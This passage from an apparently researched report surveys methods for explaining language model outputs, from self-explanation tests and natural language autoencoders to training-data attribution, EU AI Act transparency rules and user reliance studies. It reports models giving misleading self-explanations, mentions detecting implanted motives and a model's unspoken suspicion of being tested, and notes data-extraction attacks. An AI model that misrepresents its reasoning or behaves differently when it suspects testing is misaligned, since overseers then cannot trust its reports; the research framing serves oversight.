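3. A second model predicts the first model's answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, and the researchers check both predictions.

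The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations provide:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the gain is 9/30, or 30 per cent.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases. The gain was positive for every model, ranging from 11 to 37 per cent. The result held when they used chains of thought instead of explanations written for users. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer twice. The gain for Qwen3-32B was 36 per cent, and even a perfect predictor could have reached only 78 per cent. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran a similar test with people as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

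But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The average gain on moral dilemmas like this was only 6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for predicting diabetes.

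Any sensible explanation of an answer might improve predictions, so an improvement doesn't prove that the model introspected. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
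| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were consistently better than those from other models, and Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that outside observers lack. However, the other models' explanations provided 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit, and the remaining 5 to 12 per cent may not come from introspection. A model has the same general tendencies when it justifies one answer as when it gives the next, so its explanations could help predict its behaviour even if it had no access to how it reached the first answer.

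All of these questions had two possible answers and a short list of features. Mayne and colleagues say that extending the test to free text is an open problem, so the test cannot yet score an explanation of an output like the museum summary.

### Training models to describe themselves

If untrained self-explanations are unreliable, developers can try to train models to give better ones. They need correct explanations to train on, and Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, get these from experiments on the model. In one experiment, a model completes "Paris is the capital of". The researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and record whether "France" changes to another answer, such as "Italy". In another, they ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint and record whether the answer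 changes. They then train a copy of the model to predict the results in words.

The table shows how often three models correctly described both whether and how Qwen3-8B's output would change.

| Model giving the explanation | Replacing activations | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

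Training made a very large difference. Removing the hint changed the answer in about half the cases, but the untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent of them.

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage over Llama to privileged access. In a third task, describing what a feature inside Llama 3.1 8B responds to, the older Llama 3 8B did as well as Llama 3.1 8B. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B did worse, but it improved a lot after the researchers trained a better translation between its activations and those of the 8B model. Part of the advantage therefore seems to come from having similar activations, which a closely related model can also have. The trained copy also describes the original model rather than itself, because training has changed the copy.

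A training method that works with planted hints may not work as well with other causes of a model's answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report in *Would this change your answer?* that a training method by Hase and Potts improved results by 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 points on more general questions.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore collected examples from real conversations. An AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and runs each version repeatedly. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min), which doesn't return numbers between those two values. The input names misled the model, which got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

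The researchers trained two Qwen models to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved on new conversations and on planted hints, which they had not been trained on. They became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations from outside. Training them to write full explanations worked less well. The larger model got better at attributing its answers to hints, but the smaller one did not. On new conversations, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

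Karvonen and colleagues found no evidence of privileged access. When they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on examples of each other's behaviour, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Li and colleagues had used nearly the same two models, so the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. To predict the effect of removing a hint from a multiple-choice question, a copy of the model may only need to work out how it would answer without the hint. A model can also learn from examples that names tend to mislead it, just as an outsider can. Its self-explanations would then become more accurate without meeting Lindsey's grounding condition.

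### Translating activations into text

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, don't ask the model for its own account. They use two more copies of the model to translate its activations into text:

1. The researchers record an activation *h*, a long list of numbers, at one token.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives *h* and writes a description, *z*.
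3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only *z* and produces an estimate, *ĥ*.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make the error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² small, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce it further.

Without preparation, the verbalizer would produce nonsense, so the researchers first trained it to summarise the text that led to each activation. After full training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced this share only slightly, so the descriptions probably did not contain a hidden code shared by the two copies.

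Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions referred to something that affected the output. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then ended the couplet with a word such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

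The descriptions also contain many false claims, including quotations that appear nowhere in the text. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several tokens are more often true. Claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to verify than claims about the text, which anyone can check.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training goal is wrong for this purpose because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence for this. Descriptions could be matched to the right activation out of 40 in 95.0 per cent of cases, and in 94.9 per cent after one claim in each description had been made false. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence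 for any single claim. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though only on average.

Other researchers have changed the training to reduce false claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, rewarded descriptions for capturing the whole range of activations that would fit them, which made false claims increase more slowly during training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final training phase that rewarded claims a judge could verify and penalised those it could show to be false. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but using the same reward throughout training made them vague.

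Bazzani and Mossing also tried a version of the cue test. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge read the description of its activation at the mark and decided whether the mark had caused the error. The judge's results improved early in the autoencoder's training but not later, even with the better design. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

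Karvonen and colleagues found a similar result with their prompt edits. Access to a natural language autoencoder, or to either of two other tools that read activations, did not help Claude Opus 4.8 predict the effects of edits any better than it did from the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed it. For the museum summary, a description might mention the café and six o'clock without indicating that the café line led to the mistake.

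The tools have done better on models with an artificially implanted motive. In a test in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI agent discovered such a motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3 per cent of the time without one. Karvonen and colleagues think implanted motives are easier to find because they show up as ideas that appear nowhere in the prompt. They acknowledge that their own test covers only cases where someone could edit the prompt and see what happens. Researchers most want to read activations when no such edit is possible, for example to find out whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour.

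## Who can obtain these explanations, and do they help?

Suppose four people investigate why the museum summary gave the wrong closing time. The visitor has only a chat window. An employee of a tour company uses the same chatbot through a programming interface that returns probabilities. A university researcher has a different, open model and all its training data, and a fourth person works for the chatbot's developer.

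| Person | Tests on the prompt | Reasoning and activations | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | Delete a line and count how often "six" appears | The chatbot's reply, perhaps with a summary of its reasoning | None |
| Tour company | Delete a line and compare probabilities | Much the same as the visitor | Only data it supplied for fine-tuning |
| Researcher | All methods, on the open model | Everything, for the open model | Everything, for the open model |
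| Developer | All methods | Everything | Whatever the company kept |

Access to token probabilities greatly reduces the number of runs needed. If 7 per cent of summaries contain "six" when the café line is in the notice and 1 per cent do when it isn't, the visitor would need about 160 summaries of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The tour company could compare the two probabilities after one run of each version. The interface would have to let the company fix the words "The museum closes at" and include "six" among the tokens it reports, but many interfaces report only the few most likely tokens. The company can also test its own standing instructions, which the visitor never sees.

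The researcher has far more tools but is studying an open model rather than the one behind the visitor's chatbot. If the open model makes the same mistake and the researcher traces it to an old web page, the chatbot's mistake may have the same source, but the trace doesn't prove it. Only the developer can use every method on the chatbot's own model, and the developer has a stake in the findings if a publisher is suing over the output.

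### Tracing training data without the model

Someone who can't inspect a model could train a stand-in and use it to trace the original model's outputs to training data. Zhang, Deng and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier, a music generator and GPT-2 in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025). They trained stand-ins of various designs on the same data as the original model and computed TRAK scores on each one. The table gives each stand-in's linear datamodeling score (1 is perfect), measured against the original model retrained on 50 random subsets of the data.

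| Original model | Stand-in | Size compared with the original | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Same design | 1 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 | Tiny GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Same design | 1 | 0.46 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | 9 layers | 1.49 | 0.29 |
| ResNet-9 (images) | Same design | 1 | 0.32 |
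| ResNet-9 (images) | Deeper ResNet-9 | 2.28 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-9 (images) | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-9 (images) | Logistic regression | 0.001 | 0.05 |

The researchers conclude that a stand-in needs the same kind of architecture as the original, while its size matters less. That is broadly right, but choosing a model from the same family is not always enough. ResNet-18 belongs to the same family as ResNet-9 and still did worse than a plain convolutional network, which scored 0.14. For GPT-2, a somewhat smaller stand-in scored almost as well as an exact copy of the design, but even that copy scored only 0.17.

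They also trained stand-ins to imitate the original model's outputs, which someone with a suitable interface could do. The training barely changed the scores. TRAK uses gradients, and two models can give similar answers while their gradients on the same example differ.

Even a good stand-in shows only how models of a certain design tend to respond to the data. It doesn't show what happened in one particular chatbot, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't test that. They also gave every stand-in the complete training set, because without the data there are no examples to score. An outsider who lacks a model's weights may therefore be able to use a stand-in, but would still need the training data.

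### Who publishes the data?

Few developers publish their models' pretraining data or the means to reconstruct it. One or the other is available for the Allen Institute's Olmo models, EleutherAI's Pythia, the Swiss model Apertus and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, among others. The Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families are open-weight, so anyone can download the parameters, but their developers have not released the full training data. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can investigate where a model stores knowledge from a particular source only if both the parameters and the sources are fully disclosed.

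Publishing the training data doesn't make it easy to trace outputs back to it either. FineWeb, a public collection of web text, has up to 15 trillion tokens and takes up 44 terabytes. A university may be able to store that, but computing a gradient for every passage is much harder.

### The EU's public summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the content used to train it. This includes providers that release their models under free and open-source licences. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, providers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027.

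The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. It covers every phase of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, and the required detail depends on the source:

- **Public datasets:** the provider has to name the large ones.
- **Scraped websites:** the provider describes its crawlers, the collection period and the type of content, and lists the top 10 per cent of domain names by amount of content. Small companies can list the top 5 per cent or the top 1,000.
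- **Licensed and private data:** limited information is enough for licensed data. The provider need only name other private datasets if they are publicly known.
- **Users' data and synthetic data:** the provider gives minimal information about data from its users, and names any models on the market that generated training data.

The provider does not have to list individual works or give the exact mix of sources. It reports the amount of text, images or other material only by choosing among three very broad ranges. It also does not have to report documents that software fetches while the model is in use, unless the model learns from them. The European Commission notes, however, that these documents may significantly influence outputs.

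A summary like this can't explain why the chatbot wrote "six". The museum's own website is small, so its domain probably falls outside the top 10 per cent and would be missing from the list even if the developer had used it. If a large travel site is on the list, the visitor still doesn't know whether the old page about the museum was in the data, which version it was, or how many copies there were. The bigger problem is that the summary is the same for every output, so it can't show why the chatbot wrote "six" instead of "five". Finding that out requires the individual documents and either the model's parameters or a way to retrain the model.

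The summary has a different purpose, which is to help people decide whether they may have a legal claim. The European Commission also recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they used content from domains that aren't on the list, but this is voluntary. A provider that breaks the rules on the summary faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101, which sets out these fines, has applied only since 2 August 2026. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that it was left out of the August 2025 start. The EU's AI Office will check whether the summary is adequate, but not whether a provider used a particular work.

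### The right to an explanation

The AI Act also gives individuals a right to an explanation, but it covers decisions about people, not chatbot answers in general. According to the text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the right applies when all of the following are true:

- An organisation made a decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems for employment, education and access to essential services. Article 86 excludes one category on the list, critical infrastructure.
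- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law already provides the same right.

The museum visitor has no such right, but a job applicant might if an employer rejected them based on a language model's assessment of their CV. The employer, not the model's developer, would then have to give the applicant "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Such an employer often has no more access to the model than the tour company has. It could describe the procedure and test how editing the CV changes the assessment, but it couldn't trace the assessment to training data, though the wording doesn't expressly require this.

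*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. By that standard, "the software gave you a low score" would not be enough. Asking the model for its reasons might not be enough either, since its answer could be convincing but wrong and lead the applicant to challenge the wrong thing.

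It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 falls under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, along with the main duties attached to them. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One could argue that Article 86 already works because it refers directly to the list in Annex III, or that it doesn't because no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The amended Act generally applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market only if the design changes significantly after the relevant date, although public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030.

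Regulators have stronger powers than individuals. The Omnibus allows the AI Office to order a company to provide access to its AI system, explain it, and keep relevant data and documents. The Office can also appoint outside auditors. These powers cover systems made by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they are built on, including most of the leading chatbots. The visitor can't use them to settle a question about opening hours, because they are for enforcing the Act, but they could give an auditor access much closer to the developer's.

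### Why developers withhold data and reasoning

Major developers keep their training data secret mainly to protect trade secrets. Hohensinner and colleagues attribute this secrecy to economic and proprietary concerns. Competitors could learn what data to collect from a full list of sources and how to use it from the exact mix. The European Commission accepted this argument when it left the mix out of the required summary.

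Developers also protect reasoning from competitors, who could train their own models on it. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it did not show users the raw chain of thought, citing competitive advantage, user experience and its wish to monitor the reasoning. A user who sees only a summary can't run tests that cut off or alter the original reasoning.

**Privacy** is a reason not to publish training data, since web text and users' conversations contain personal information. But keeping the dataset private doesn't fully protect it. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes attacks that reconstruct sensitive training data from a model, including personal details and company secrets. A tool that returns the training passages behind an output could make such attacks easier.

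**Security** concerns can restrict even the tour company's modest access. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of two older OpenAI models through OpenAI's ordinary interface for less than 20 dollars. Such attacks give developers a reason to limit the probabilities they return, but those limits also make prompt attribution harder.

**Cost** explains why developers don't trace every output, but it is a weak reason for withholding a list of sources that they already have.

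Rights holders reply that they can't enforce a right if they don't know whether anyone used their work. The European Commission largely agrees, and links transparency to the right to an effective legal remedy. It adds that data disclosure can help researchers assess a model's limitations and help companies check how diverse the training data is. The case for disclosure to auditors is even stronger, because outsiders can't easily verify a developer's own account of its data.

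Most of these reasons apply more to publishing everything than to giving confidential access. An auditor bound by secrecy could search the training data for a publisher's articles, or have the developer retrain a small model without them, and report only the result. This would not reveal the dataset to competitors. The publisher, which now has to trust the developer, would have to trust the auditor.

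### Do explanations help people judge answers?

Most users will only ever see written reasons and links to sources. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si and colleagues (2023) compared the two in experiments with 80 crowdworkers who checked factual claims. Some read a language model's verdict and reasons, and others read passages from a search system. The two groups were similarly accurate, and those who read the model's reasons were faster, but they relied on the model too much when its reasons were wrong. Showing them arguments for and against each claim reduced this overreliance but did not make them significantly more accurate than people who read the search results. Combining the model's reasons with the search results was no better than the search results alone.

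Kim and colleagues (2025) separated these effects in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Adding an explanation made people more likely to rely on an answer, whether or not it was correct. They relied less on incorrect answers that came with sources or with explanations that contradicted themselves.

Explanations can appear to help even when they only make people accept more answers, right or wrong. Suppose a chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time, and explanations raise the share of answers that people accept from 70 to 80 per cent, for right and wrong answers alike. People then make the correct choice, accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, 68 per cent of the time instead of 62, even though they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the chatbot were right only 40 per cent of the time, the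 same explanations would reduce correct choices from 46 to 44 per cent. Researchers therefore have to report results for right and wrong answers separately.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. People were better at judging the answers when the wording of the explanation reflected the model's own confidence. Developers can make this improvement easily, and it doesn't require the explanation to identify any causes. Confident wording can mislead people when the answer is wrong, as it did the New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether its invented cases were real.

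The evidence on training examples is less direct. Giang Nguyen, Kim and Anh Nguyen (2021), in *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, tested explanations of image classifiers on 320 lay people and 11 experts. Maps of important pixels were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. When distinguishing dog breeds, people who saw the maps did worse than the classifier by itself.

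Those training images were chosen for their similarity, not their influence. A person can compare two pictures of dogs at a glance, but a web page behind a chatbot's answer is harder to use. If the visitor saw an old page giving the museum's closing time as six, with its date, they might realise that the chatbot was out of date. Without the date, the page would seem to confirm the answer, so correctly showing the visitor the source of the error could make them more certain that the museum closes at six.
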